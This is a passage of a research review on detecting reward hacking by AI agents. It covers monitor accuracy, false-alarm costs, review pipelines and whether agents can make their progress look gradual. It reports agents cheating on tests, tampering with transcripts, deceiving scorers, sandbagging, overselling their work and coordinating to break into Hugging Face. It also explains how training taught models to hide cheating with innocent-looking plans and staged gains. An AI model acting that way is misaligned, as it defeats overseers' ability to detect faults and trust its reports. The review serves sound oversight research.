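|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 332 | 290 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 169 | 190 |
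| Instructions, a fixed format | 301 | 283 | 263 |
| Health, certain words | 91 | Not detected | Not detected |
| Health, tone | 68 | Not detected | Not detected |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | Not detected | Not detected |

Both versions of the monitor missed the same three runs. In each of the other three, the version with scores was further off, with a total error of 300 steps compared with 217 for the version without. Three runs are too few to show that scores do harm, but they show no sign of a benefit.

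However, the monitor judged each training step separately, without any record of earlier steps, so it couldn't have detected a jump in the scores. It had no way to tell whether a score of 0.9 followed one of 0.4 or 0.89. The signal was also weak. Wang, Hao and colleagues dated the start of hacking to roughly when the bonus had raised the average score by 0.08 to 0.12 and the trick had become common among high-scoring answers.

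They also built an agent that could compare early and late steps, run calculations on the scores, and choose what to inspect next. Using the same underlying model as the simple monitor, it found all six runs, with a total error of 120 steps. A general coding agent using that model also found all six, with a total error of 198 steps. Memory and the ability to compare steps probably helped a lot. But these agents could also examine far more answers, so the result doesn't show that the scores caused the improvement.

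The comparison also covers hundreds of training steps, during which a trick spreads gradually through a model's answers. One command can completely change an agent's session, so a series of scores might be more useful within a session.

### Reading the session

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a monitor depends on the agent's written reasoning. They collected 331 command-line tasks, such as configuring a server or training a model, with tests that an agent can pass without doing the intended work. They told agents built on three leading models to look for ways to do this, which produced 3,632 successful hacks. For comparison, they used 2,352 honest successes by agents that weren't given this instruction. GPT-5.4 then rated every session for suspiciousness from 0 to 1.

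GPT-5.4 had an AUC of 0.97 with the full reasoning visible, and it caught 82% of the hacks at a threshold that flagged 5% of the honest sessions. With only the commands and their output, its AUC was still 0.92, but it caught just 44% of the hacks while also flagging 5% of honest sessions. The AUC fell so little because it takes every threshold into account, including many that would flag too many honest sessions to be practical.

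The 82% is inflated because those transcripts still contained the instruction to cheat. In an intermediate version, Bercovich and colleagues removed the instruction and reworded the reasoning so it no longer openly mentioned hacking. GPT-5.4 caught 62% of those hacks. The fall from 62% to 44% is a better estimate of how much the reasoning helped the monitor.

Even this comparison is flawed, because all the hacking agents had been told to cheat and none of the honest ones had. A monitor could therefore do well by recognizing traces of that instruction. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) report finding such traces in 34% of the reworded transcripts. They also ran GPT-5.4 on a third group, agents that had been told to cheat but hadn't earned a reward by doing so. Its median suspicion score was 0.94 for this group and 0.05 for the ordinary honest sessions. About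 half of the group had solved the task legitimately. The rest had earned nothing, and some may have tried to cheat and failed.

#### A much smaller monitor

Belenky and colleagues trained their own monitor on the same data after removing the transcripts with obvious traces. Its encoder, a small neural network, turns each session into 128 numbers, and a simple classifier uses them to estimate the probability of a hack. On tasks it hadn't seen in training, the monitor caught 83% of the hacks at a 5% false positive rate, even though the third group counted as honest in this test. Without that group, it caught 91%, while GPT-5.4 caught 71% of the same hacks. They estimate the encoder costs about a ten-thousandth as much to run.

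The encoder had an advantage, since it learned from thousands of labeled sessions, while GPT-5.4 had only a written prompt. The encoder also relied heavily on the agent's reasoning. A version trained only on commands and output caught 23%. When another model reworded the reasoning in 30 hacks that the encoder had caught, the encoder missed 7 of them.

Belenky and colleagues deleted one action at a time and recorded how the encoder's score changed, to find which actions it depended on. In the hacking sessions, about 54% of the total effect came from the first fifth of the session. The agents typically inspected the tests first and exploited them afterwards. A jump in measured progress can come only after the exploit, so a progress monitor would flag such sessions after a reader could already have become suspicious.

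#### Finding the guilty command

Recognizing that a session contains a hack is easier than identifying the commands that make up the hack. Li and colleagues tested eight models on the second task using HackBench, their collection of 169 AI research sessions. Claude Opus 5 did best. On average, 70% of the commands it named were part of a hack, and it found 73% of all the commands that were. Its average F1 score was 65 out of 100, compared with 53 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 for GLM-5.2.

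Every session in HackBench contains a hack, so the results can't measure how often these models would wrongly flag an agent that hadn't hacked. The natural hacks may also be easier than average to spot, because Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search for candidates, and any hack it missed would not have been included.

A progress curve might help with this task. If the score jumps between commands 180 and 185, a reviewer can start with those five commands instead of the 264 in a typical session. But the agent may have cheated much earlier. If it adds test data to its training set, the score won't rise until it has retrained the model and evaluated it again, perhaps hours later.

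#### Looking inside the model

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) monitors a language model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers that the model's layers compute as it writes and that determine the next word. Only someone running the model can obtain them. The monitor feeds these states to small classifiers and adds 22 simple features of the finished code and tests. On 40,552 sessions with unseen programming problems, it caught 99% of the shortcuts at a false positive rate of 1%. It added about 8 milliseconds to each session.

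The sessions were much simpler than those in Terminal Wrench. One small model, Qwen3-8B, had at most three turns to solve each problem, and its instructions permitted shortcuts. Under neutral instructions, it took them in only 0.9% of 4,000 sessions. Most of the shortcuts were detectable from the finished files alone. A classifier that used only the 22 file features averaged an AUC of 0.985 among attempts at the same problem, compared with 0.997 for the full system. HackTrace also did worse on unfamiliar kinds of cheating. When Jiang and colleagues left test tampering out of the training data, the AUC for detecting it was only 0.76 to 0.82.

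Some of their detectors were also bad at recognizing attempted shortcuts, a weakness that a progress monitor would share. The researchers labeled attempts separately from successes, which passed the visible tests but failed hidden tests. Where the agent could edit the tests, the test data contained 2,478 attempts and only 333 successes. Detectors trained only on successes had AUCs from 0.13 to 0.65 for recognizing attempts, and most were worse than chance. A monitor that flags only sudden passes would miss every failed attempt, so it could have caught at most about one in seven of the attempts in this data.

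Failed attempts to cheat matter when testing whether an agent is willing to cheat, or when training it not to. They matter less to an employer who only wants to avoid accepting fake work. Jiang and colleagues used HackTrace for training by subtracting its score from the reward. Cheats made up 82% to 91% of the model's passing solutions without this penalty and 1% to 5% with a strong one.

### Detection rates side by side

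The table covers the monitors with a known true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. It leaves out TRACE, whose results are F1 scores; HackBench, which has no honest sessions; and the 60% from *CUDA-L1*, which has no matching false positive rate.

| Monitor | What it sees | Test data | False positive rate | Hacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Reasoning, actions and the instruction to cheat | Terminal Wrench, 5,984 sessions | 5% | 82% |
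| GPT-5.4 | Reworded reasoning and actions | Same | 5% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | Actions only | Same | 5% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4, rerun by Belenky and colleagues | Reworded reasoning and actions | 442 Terminal Wrench sessions | 5% | 71% |
| Encoder | Reworded reasoning and actions | Same 442 | 5% | 91% |
| Encoder | Reworded reasoning and actions | 690 sessions, including agents told to cheat that did not | 5% | 83% |
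| Encoder trained on actions | Actions only | Unseen Terminal Wrench tasks | 5% | 23% |
| HackTrace | Internal states and final files | 40,552 short coding sessions | 1% | 99% |

HackTrace's figure isn't comparable with the others because its sessions were very short and its shortcuts were easy to see in the files. The fairest comparisons are between rows that share the same sessions. They show that hiding the reasoning lowers GPT-5.4's figure by 18 percentage points, and that a specialized monitor can beat a much larger general one on data like the specialized monitor's training data. A false positive rate of 5% may be too high where cheating is rare.

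### What a progress signal could add

A progress curve could help most when the monitor can't read the agent's reasoning. GPT-5.4 missed 56% of the hacks in that condition, and customers who use a model through its developer's service often can't see the reasoning either. A curve might also help when the reasoning is visible but misleading, as with the added minus sign.

But a monitor that reads an agent's actions already has part of the progress curve, because the output includes the results of any tests the agent runs, such as 5 of 40 passing. The curve adds information only if the monitor also measures progress between those test runs, or has data on how fast honest agents usually progress on such tasks.

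A second signal also adds little if it catches the same hacks as the first. Belenky and colleagues tried combining their two encoders on 500 sessions, 167 of which were hacks. The encoder that read the reasoning caught 143. The one that read only actions caught 74, but the first had missed just 7 of these, and the second added 43 false alarms. A progress signal could easily have the same problem, even if it worked fairly well alone.

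### An experiment that would settle it

Running the same monitor with and without the curve, on tasks it has never seen, would directly test whether the curve helps. Terminal Wrench contains suitable sessions. In thousands of attempts, Claude Opus 4.6, one of its three agents, was told to cheat, and it produced 1,119 successful hacks and 1,027 legitimate solutions. A monitor couldn't tell these two groups apart by traces of the instruction, which both received, or by the final score, since both earned the reward. The other two agents produced only 189 legitimate solutions combined, so including them would let a monitor score well by recognizing which model was at work.

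Researchers would obtain the curves by replaying each session and running the task's tests on a copy of the files after every command that changed something. Like Shen and colleagues, they would lose some sessions that can't be replayed. Tasks with one or two tests would produce almost no curve, so researchers should report results separately by number of tests.

The monitor would then judge each session in four versions:

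1. the transcript alone;
2. the transcript with the session's curve and the progress expected from honest sessions on other tasks;
3. the transcript with a curve from a different session on the same task;
4. the curve and expected progress alone.

The third version, which uses the wrong curve, is a control. If it helped as much as the right curve, the improvement would have come from something else, such as a longer prompt that led the monitor to check more carefully. Researchers should test all four versions with the reworded reasoning and again with actions only, since the curve may help in one condition and not the other. In each test, they would set the threshold to flag 5% of honest sessions and compare the share of hacks caught.

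The number of hacks needed depends on how often the two versions of the monitor disagree. If they disagree on a share $q$ of the hacks and the curve raises the detection rate by $d$, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement requires about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q} + 0.84\sqrt{q-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

hacks. Suppose the curve lets the monitor catch 10% of the hacks that it would otherwise have missed, counted as a share of all hacks, and makes it lose 4%. Then $q$ is 0.14, $d$ is 0.06 and $n$ is about 300. The 1,119 hacks would be enough if they were independent, but several come from each task and probably resemble one another. The margin of error should therefore come from resampling whole tasks rather than single sessions.

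Researchers should also read the honest sessions that the monitor flags only when it is given the progress curve. Some will contain real breakthroughs, and counting them would show how much honest work the monitor wrongly flags as cheating to catch the extra hacks.

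## How many false alarms are acceptable, and what should a flag trigger?

A monitor can be worth running even if nine out of ten of its flags are false, as long as checking a flag takes little effort and nothing irreversible happens before the check. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how common cheating is, how much effort a review takes, and how much harm undetected cheating would do. Automatically discarding flagged work is much harder to justify than reviewing it.

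### A hundred thousand sessions

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions and the agent misbehaves in 1% of them. Suppose also that the monitor matches GPT-5.4's rates on Terminal Wrench when it was given only the agents' actions, catching 44% of misbehaving sessions and flagging 5% of honest ones. It flags 440 of the 1,000 misbehaving sessions and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones, so about 8% of its flags are correct.

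| Base rate | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 440 | 4,950 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 440 | 99 | 82% |
| 10% | 5% | 4,400 | 4,500 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 44 | 4,995 | 0.9% |

Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% helps a lot, but the gain would be smaller than in the table, which keeps the true positive rate at 44%. A real monitor would need a stricter threshold, so it would catch fewer cheats. If it caught only 10%, it would raise 100 true alarms and 99 false ones.

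For half of all flags to be correct, the false positive rate $f$ has to be

$$f = \frac{b\,t}{1-b}$$

where $b$ is the base rate and $t$ the true positive rate. With $b$ at 1% and $t$ at 44%, that is 0.44%, or about one honest session in 225.

Researchers often accept much higher false alarm rates in experiments. Kezendirane set a pass mark that allowed false alarms on up to 20% of honest failures. Gemini did far better, with one false alarm in 44 honest sessions, but with so few sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06% to 12%. Across 99,000 honest sessions, that would mean about 60 to 12,000 false alarms.

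### How common misbehavior is

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the AI research organization Transluce. It used a language model to judge about 8,600 real coding sessions for overselling, where the agent makes its work sound more complete or certain than it is, and monitor evasion, where the agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests.

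Zhang counted a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code to production. In SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions, the rates of severe cases were 1.9% for monitor evasion and 1.8% for overselling. In Transluce's sessions, they were 0.0% and 0.1%. Transluce had no severe evasion in 3,671 sessions, so its true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. Even then, a company like Transluce that used the SWE-chat rate would overestimate severe evasion about twentyfold.

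Rates of reward hacking also differ widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan, which ran agents through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward in 0.8% of the tests and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan designed these tests to find reward hacking, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower.

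The next table applies the same monitor, with its 44% and 5%, to some of these rates and to two from earlier sections.

| Setting | Behavior counted | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of a model for office-style work | Confirmed reward hacks | 0.09% | 0.8% |
| Gray Swan tests, GPT-6.2 Astra | Reward hacking | 0.8% | 7% |
| Public coding sessions | Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 15% |
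| Long software projects, GPT-5.5 | Deliberate exploits | 26% | 76% |
| Gray Swan tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Reward hacking | 62.8% | 94% |

The behaviors differ, and a monitor's error rates would vary across the five settings. But if a company switched between these models, its monitor's precision could change from 7% to 94% even if the monitor stayed the same.

### What reviewers have had to handle

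AI auditors can now do much of the reading. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested five models on MALT, METR's collection of labeled transcripts. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to judge the transcripts. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Hall and Thompson still think these auditors are unsuitable where someone must catch almost every case, because catching more cases means reviewing more false alarms.

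OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives a figure of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. An auditor that caught 98% of cases at a 5% false positive rate would have that precision if the base rate were about 3%, and a precision of 17% if it were 1%.

Reviews can also be expensive. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in cybersecurity tests broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts and, according to Hall and Thompson, spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, checking the 5,390 flags in the first example would cost about $1.6 million. A routine review should cost far less, because METR was reconstructing a whole incident and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

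OpenAI limits the work that reaches people by monitoring in layers. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (classifiers that read the model's internal activity), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. The probes check every token the model produces and pass anomalies to automated investigators, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

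*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an earlier version, in which GPT-5.4 Thinking read the company's internal coding sessions after they ended and sent suspicious ones to people. OpenAI reported that in about five months the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions and escalated about 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests by its own staff, which gives some idea of the human workload. Fewer than one session in 10,000 was escalated, so the false positive rate at this last stage must have been tiny. But a low rate doesn't show that the system catches risky conduct, because a system that escalated nothing would have a rate of zero. OpenAI says it can't yet measure with confidence how many cases the system misses in real traffic.

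#### Measuring the base rate with an imperfect monitor

Hall and Thompson consider AI auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. If a monitor flags a share $q$ of all sessions, the base rate is

$$b = \frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

Estimating the base rate of cheating from the share of sessions flagged works well when cheating is common, but when it is rare, a small error in the false positive rate can change the estimate a lot. Suppose an auditor catches 98% of cheats and flags 5.93% of all sessions. If its false positive rate is 5%, then 1% of sessions involve cheating. If the false positive rate is 4.5%, the base rate is about 1.5%, and if it is 5.5%, the base rate is about 0.5%. Telling a base rate of 1% from one of 0.5% therefore requires a very precise measurement of the false positive rate.

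Reviewing a random sample avoids that problem, provided someone confirms every suspected case. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) calculates that ruling out a violation rate of 5% takes about 75 transcripts with no violations found if people read them and catch 80% of violations, or about 120 if an automated scanner catches half. By the same reasoning, ruling out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence would take about 370 transcripts with human readers or 600 with the scanner. The sample should include sessions that the monitor didn't flag, since those contain the cheating it missed.

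### When a flag is worth reviewing

Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged session involves misbehavior, $V$ the value of catching it and $C$ the cost of a review. Ignoring the flag costs $pV$ on average and reviewing it costs $C$, so a review is worthwhile when

$$pV > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{V}$$

If a review costs £50 and an undetected cheat costs £1,000, reviewing flags is worthwhile when more than 5% of them are correct. The monitor in the first example meets this threshold, although 92% of its flags are false. Reviewing all 5,390 flags would cost £269,500 and prevent £440,000 of harm. Reviewing all 100,000 sessions would cost £5 million and prevent at most £1 million.

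But the 8% is an average, and the threshold applies to each flag. Suppose the 1,000 most suspicious flags include 300 of the cheats. The other 4,390 include 140, or about 3%, which is below the threshold. Reviewing only the top 1,000 would produce a net gain of £250,000, compared with £170,500 for reviewing them all. The company should review the most suspicious flags first and stop when the probability that the next one is a cheat drops to 5%.

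The rule also determines how strong the evidence from a jump has to be. Reaching a probability of 5% takes a likelihood ratio of about 5 when the base rate is 1%, and about 53 when it is 0.1%. A monitor with a 44% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate has a ratio of 8.8, so acting on its flags would be worthwhile in the first company but a waste of money in the second.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognize a share $s$ of cheats, wrongly reject a share $g$ of honest sessions, and each wrongly rejected session costs $D$, the condition becomes

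$$p\,s\,V > C + (1-p)\,g\,D$$

With $s$ at 80%, $g$ at 5% and $D$ at £500, the threshold rises from 5% to about 9%, so the monitor's average flag, at 8%, no longer meets it.

Catching cheats may also deter cheating. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) study when random audits make honest work the better choice for an agent. Rare audits can be enough if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance which sessions the auditor will pick. They conclude that if an agent can erase the evidence, deterrence requires making cheating less rewarding, for example by giving credit for stopping, or making concealment harder. Credit for stopping would give the agent a reason to admit failure honestly, which would also leave fewer cheats for the monitor to find.

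### Two signals instead of one

Adding a different kind of evidence can raise precision a lot. At a base rate of 1%, the odds of cheating are 1:99. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises them to 10:99, a probability of 9%. A second, independent signal with the same ratio raises them to 100:99, a probability of 50%.

The two signals have to be independent among honest sessions and, separately, among cheating sessions. Across all sessions they will be correlated anyway, because cheating can cause both. The table assumes that each signal appears in 50% of cheating sessions and 5% of honest ones, again with 100,000 sessions and a base rate of 1%.

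| Relationship between the signals | Cheats with both | Honest sessions with both | Combined likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 0.25% | 100 | 50% |
| Correlated in honest sessions only | 25% | 2% | 12.5 | 11% |
| Correlated in both | 40% | 2% | 20 | 17% |
| Always appear together | 50% | 5% | 10 | 9% |

Correlation among honest sessions is the main reason a second signal helps less. In the second case, an honest session with one signal has a 40% chance of having the other, and the second signal loses nearly all its benefit. A very large step and a very early finish would probably be correlated like this, since a single honest insight can cause both. An unexplained edit to a test file is a better signal to pair with a jump, for the same reason that suspicious answers were a better signal to pair with large gains in the Chicago retest.

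Requiring both signals also misses more cheats. If the signals are independent, the monitor flags 250 of the 1,000 cheats instead of 500. Flagging sessions with either signal would catch 750 but raise more than 9,600 false alarms. Instead of choosing between these rules, a company could calculate the probability that each session is a cheat and review the sessions where it exceeds $C/V$.

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) compares two checks on 505 confirmed reward hacks. A panel that saw only the submitted work missed 33, and a programmatic audit of the execution missed 38. Together, the checks would miss two or three if their misses were independent, but could miss as many as 33 if they overlapped. The count includes only hacks that reviewers had confirmed, so it leaves out any that everyone missed.

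### From a flag to a decision

A company can run automated checks first and have people review only the sessions that are still flagged. The example below starts with the 5,390 flags and uses invented rates for how many sessions stay flagged after each check. Automated reading leaves 90% of the cheating sessions and 20% of the honest ones flagged. Rerunning the work with the original tests and some hidden ones leaves 85% of the remaining cheating sessions and 20% of the remaining honest ones flagged.

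| Stage | Cheats still under suspicion | Honest sessions still under suspicion | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's flag | 440 | 4,950 | 8% |
| Automated reading | 396 | 990 | 29% |
| Clean rerun and hidden tests | 337 | 198 | 63% |

At half an hour each, people would spend about 270 hours reviewing the remaining 535 cases instead of about 2,700 hours reviewing all the flags. But they would miss the 103 cheats that the automatic checks wrongly cleared.

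A model reading a flagged session should begin with the steps around the jump. In the training experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, the agents that best located the start of hacking first searched broadly for a possible trick. They then found one point before it took hold and one after, and narrowed the range between them. Comparing only the first and last points could show that hacking had occurred but not where it began. The same search works on saved copies of an agent's files. If the number of passing tests rose once and stayed up, nine test runs are enough to find the responsible command among 264, because each run halves the range.

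The reader must also be willing to conclude that nothing is wrong. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes auditors that learned to manufacture alarming findings when training rewarded them. Rosu and Wang had to include cases with nothing to find to keep false positives low. *Occamy-1.0* confirms a hack only when a specific action can be causally linked to manipulation of the evaluation. Cases with missing evidence stay marked as unknown for a person to examine.

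Asking the agent whether it cheated is easy but unreliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

The next step is to rerun the finished work on a fresh machine with the original tests restored, which would settle the time-zone case. The graders' files should go onto a machine only after the agent can no longer access it, as the *Occamy-1.0* developers also do.

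Rerunning the agent itself is a much weaker check. If an agent honestly solves a task in one attempt out of ten, five new attempts have a 59% chance of all failing. Treating those failures as proof of cheating would penalize the honest successes that are hardest to repeat.

Hidden tests catch programs that recognize the visible tests. A copied solution can pass both sets of tests, so if copying is against the rules, the reviewer still has to check the log to see where the solution came from.

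Human review comes last because people's time is expensive and they aren't always the best judges. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports 104 human audits of 22 records of AI research. Even with help from an AI model, the auditors had an AUC of 0.588 for telling sabotaged work from honest work, compared with 0.743 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.731 for Claude Fable 5.1. People identified 22% of the sabotage methods, with half credit for partial answers, and Fable 5.1 identified 37%.

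People may be better at spotting reward hacking than sabotage, because an edited test file is probably easier to see than sabotage designed to look like ordinary research. But the result is still a good reason not to ask a reviewer for a verdict on a million-character transcript. Reviewers are more useful for deciding questions that the earlier checks leave open, such as whether the instructions allowed the agent to look up a published method.

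### Delaying, stopping and discarding

Holding a finished result until the checks are complete is usually the least disruptive response to a flag. If the agent was honest, the only harm is that its work arrives a few hours late. The delay matters more if other work is waiting for the result, but people can often continue with a provisional copy.

Stopping an agent mid-session is more disruptive, and frequent interruptions can defeat their purpose. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent used to wait for permission before acting outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it works. Frustrated users switched to a mode with no restrictions. OpenAI now lets a second agent review these actions. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied seven. The agent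 found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

If an agent could do serious harm while it works, it is sensible to stop it on weak evidence. SecurityWeek reports that high-priority alerts at OpenAI immediately page security and research staff, who must pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If a break-in would cost £10 million and a pause costs £5,000, a 0.05% chance of a break-in is enough to justify the pause.

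Discarding flagged work is the most harmful response because it can't be undone once the files are deleted. In the first example, the company would lose 11 honest sessions for every cheating session it removed, and breakthroughs would probably be overrepresented among them. Suppose that 100 of its 99,000 honest sessions contain breakthroughs, and that the monitor flags 60% of these but only 5% of the others. The overall false positive rate is still about 5%, but the company would throw away 60 of its 100 breakthroughs. If each breakthrough is worth 100 ordinary sessions, the company would lose 10% of the total value of its honest work.

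GPT-5.5's tenfold cut in the response time of the robot-control model, described earlier, is the kind of success that false alarms put at risk. A false positive rate that counts every session equally would barely change if the monitor flagged this one among thousands. A company that plans to act automatically on flags should therefore weight false alarms by the value of the work flagged, or at least measure separately how often the monitor flags the best honest results.

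The same choice arises when developers select sessions to train a new model. *Occamy-1.0* warns that keeping sessions just because they score well can give the model exploits to imitate. But removing every session with a jump would leave the model few examples of honest work that succeeds suddenly. Developers therefore have to check the sessions before deciding which to keep.

### Results that can be checked completely

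If someone can verify a result completely, how the agent got it matters much less. Cheating can cause harm through reliance on bad work and through whatever the agent did along the way, and verification removes the first harm. In the earlier example, suppose £900 of the £1,000 was the cost of relying on a faulty result. Once the company knows the result is correct, the remaining harm is £100, and the probability of cheating needed to justify a £50 review rises from 5% to 50%.

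For example, a computer can quickly check the 16-input sorting network that an agent wrote down from memory, because a network that sorts all 65,536 possible lists of 16 zeros and ones will sort any list of 16 items. A computer can also check a formal proof, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one.

Most software falls well short of this. The 40 tests in the time-zone session cover only a sample of the dates and places the program will have to handle, so a faulty shortcut could still pass them all. The check is also only meaningful if the agent can't tamper with the verifier.

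A correct result can still come from a harmful session. In one of the Gray Swan scenarios that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Measuring the free space would still confirm that the agent had succeeded.

OpenAI met a related problem with the internal model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's later report that the model had shown unwanted behavior in internal use that existing evaluations had not captured. Mathematicians can check the disproof without knowing about that behavior. But their checks would not reveal what else the model did when it worked alone for long periods, so OpenAI had to investigate that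 separately.

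## Can a monitored agent make its progress look gradual?

An agent that expects a monitor to look for jumps could probably make its progress look gradual. It could forge the record of its session, or cheat early and let the results appear slowly. Protecting the record would prevent forgery but not the second method, because that method leaves every entry in the record accurate.

No known experiment has tested whether agents can make their progress look gradual to evade a jump detector. But in July 2026 hundreds of agents spent days trying to make illegitimate success look legitimate, and in several training experiments models learned to hide cheating from other kinds of monitor.

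### The ExploitGym incident

The July agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts from the incident, which led to the Hugging Face break-in. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

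OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Within hours they worked out how to produce the secret string for any task without breaking into the program. Submitting the string would have earned a pass, but the agents had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that a scorer would read each transcript, find where the string first appeared, and reject any answer obtained the wrong way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI never implemented this check.

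The imagined check is much like a monitor of abrupt success, since both depend on how the agent reached the answer as well as on whether it is right. Agents described themselves as "poisoned" once the string had appeared in their transcripts, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at it. Many then looked for ways to make a pass look legitimate by interfering with the target programs, the records or the grading. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

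At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. METR found altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The alterations were all small tests and easy to recognize, though METR can't rule out that it missed subtler ones. It found no agent that had removed an earlier appearance of the string from the real transcript. In their written reasoning, the agents planned to deceive the automated scorer and hardly ever mentioned deceiving people.

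OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. This is hard to reconcile with METR's report, which found altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The two organizations may be referring to different logs, but anyone designing a monitor would need to know which logs an agent can affect.

The incident is good evidence that believing there is a check on how they succeed can change what agents do. The agents had an answer that would have passed, and many worked to disguise where it came from. Fear of the check did not lead them to work honestly, which was often impossible anyway, and their efforts to get around it caused a good deal of harm.

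However, it was not a test of a jump detector, because no monitor was measuring progress. The agents wanted their success to appear to have the right cause, whether or not it looked gradual. The 7% is also not an estimate of how often agents tamper in ordinary work, because METR's transcripts came mostly from agents that had joined an unauthorized message board, many of them while stuck on impossible tasks.

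### How penalties teach concealment

The ExploitGym agents planned their deception, but training can produce concealment without a plan. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. If a monitor's flag lowers the score, the model can avoid the penalty by working honestly or by cheating in a way the monitor misses. Training reinforces whichever of these the model tries and is rewarded for.

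Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) observed this at OpenAI and reported it in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They first used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable model during its training on coding tasks. GPT-4o caught 95% of the instances of two widespread hacks when given the model's reasoning and actions, compared with 60% when given only the actions.

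They then trained a second model on tasks where it could alter the tests, although its instructions forbade this. To earn the reward, it had to pass the tests without triggering a monitor that read its reasoning. The model cheated less than one trained without the monitor and produced more honest solutions. But it still cheated often, and the monitor's true positive rate fell to nearly zero because the model had learned to write harmless-looking plans before altering the tests.

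A jump detector used in this way could lose its value too. In the invented rates from earlier, jumps appear in 60 of every 100 cheating sessions and 20 of every 100 honest ones. If training withholds the reward from every session with a jump, the other 40 cheating sessions still receive it, so the model learns to cheat gradually. It may also learn to hold back honest breakthroughs. If jumps became equally rare in both groups, say 5 in 100, the likelihood ratio, now 3, would fall to 1, and a jump would no longer be worth reviewing.

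#### Why an accurate monitor can fail

A monitor that is accurate before training may not stay accurate during it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model on coding problems whose tests it could overwrite. They penalized attempts flagged by either a language model judge or a probe of the model's internal activity, but most training runs still ended in cheating.

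They also simulated monitors by randomly making a fixed share of the true labels wrong. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these simulated monitors did as well as or better than real ones that had been at least as accurate before training. The simulated monitors' mistakes followed no pattern, so the model could not learn to exploit them.

The rewards in this experiment show how little a monitor has to slip before cheating pays. Passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5. If a flag costs 3 points and the monitor catches a share $r$ of cheats, a cheat earns on average

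$$3.5 - 3r$$

points. At 90% that is 0.8, less than the roughly 1.25 that Wong and colleagues calculate for an honest attempt. Cheating becomes the better choice once $r$ falls below 75%, so the model needs to find only a modest weakness in the monitor.

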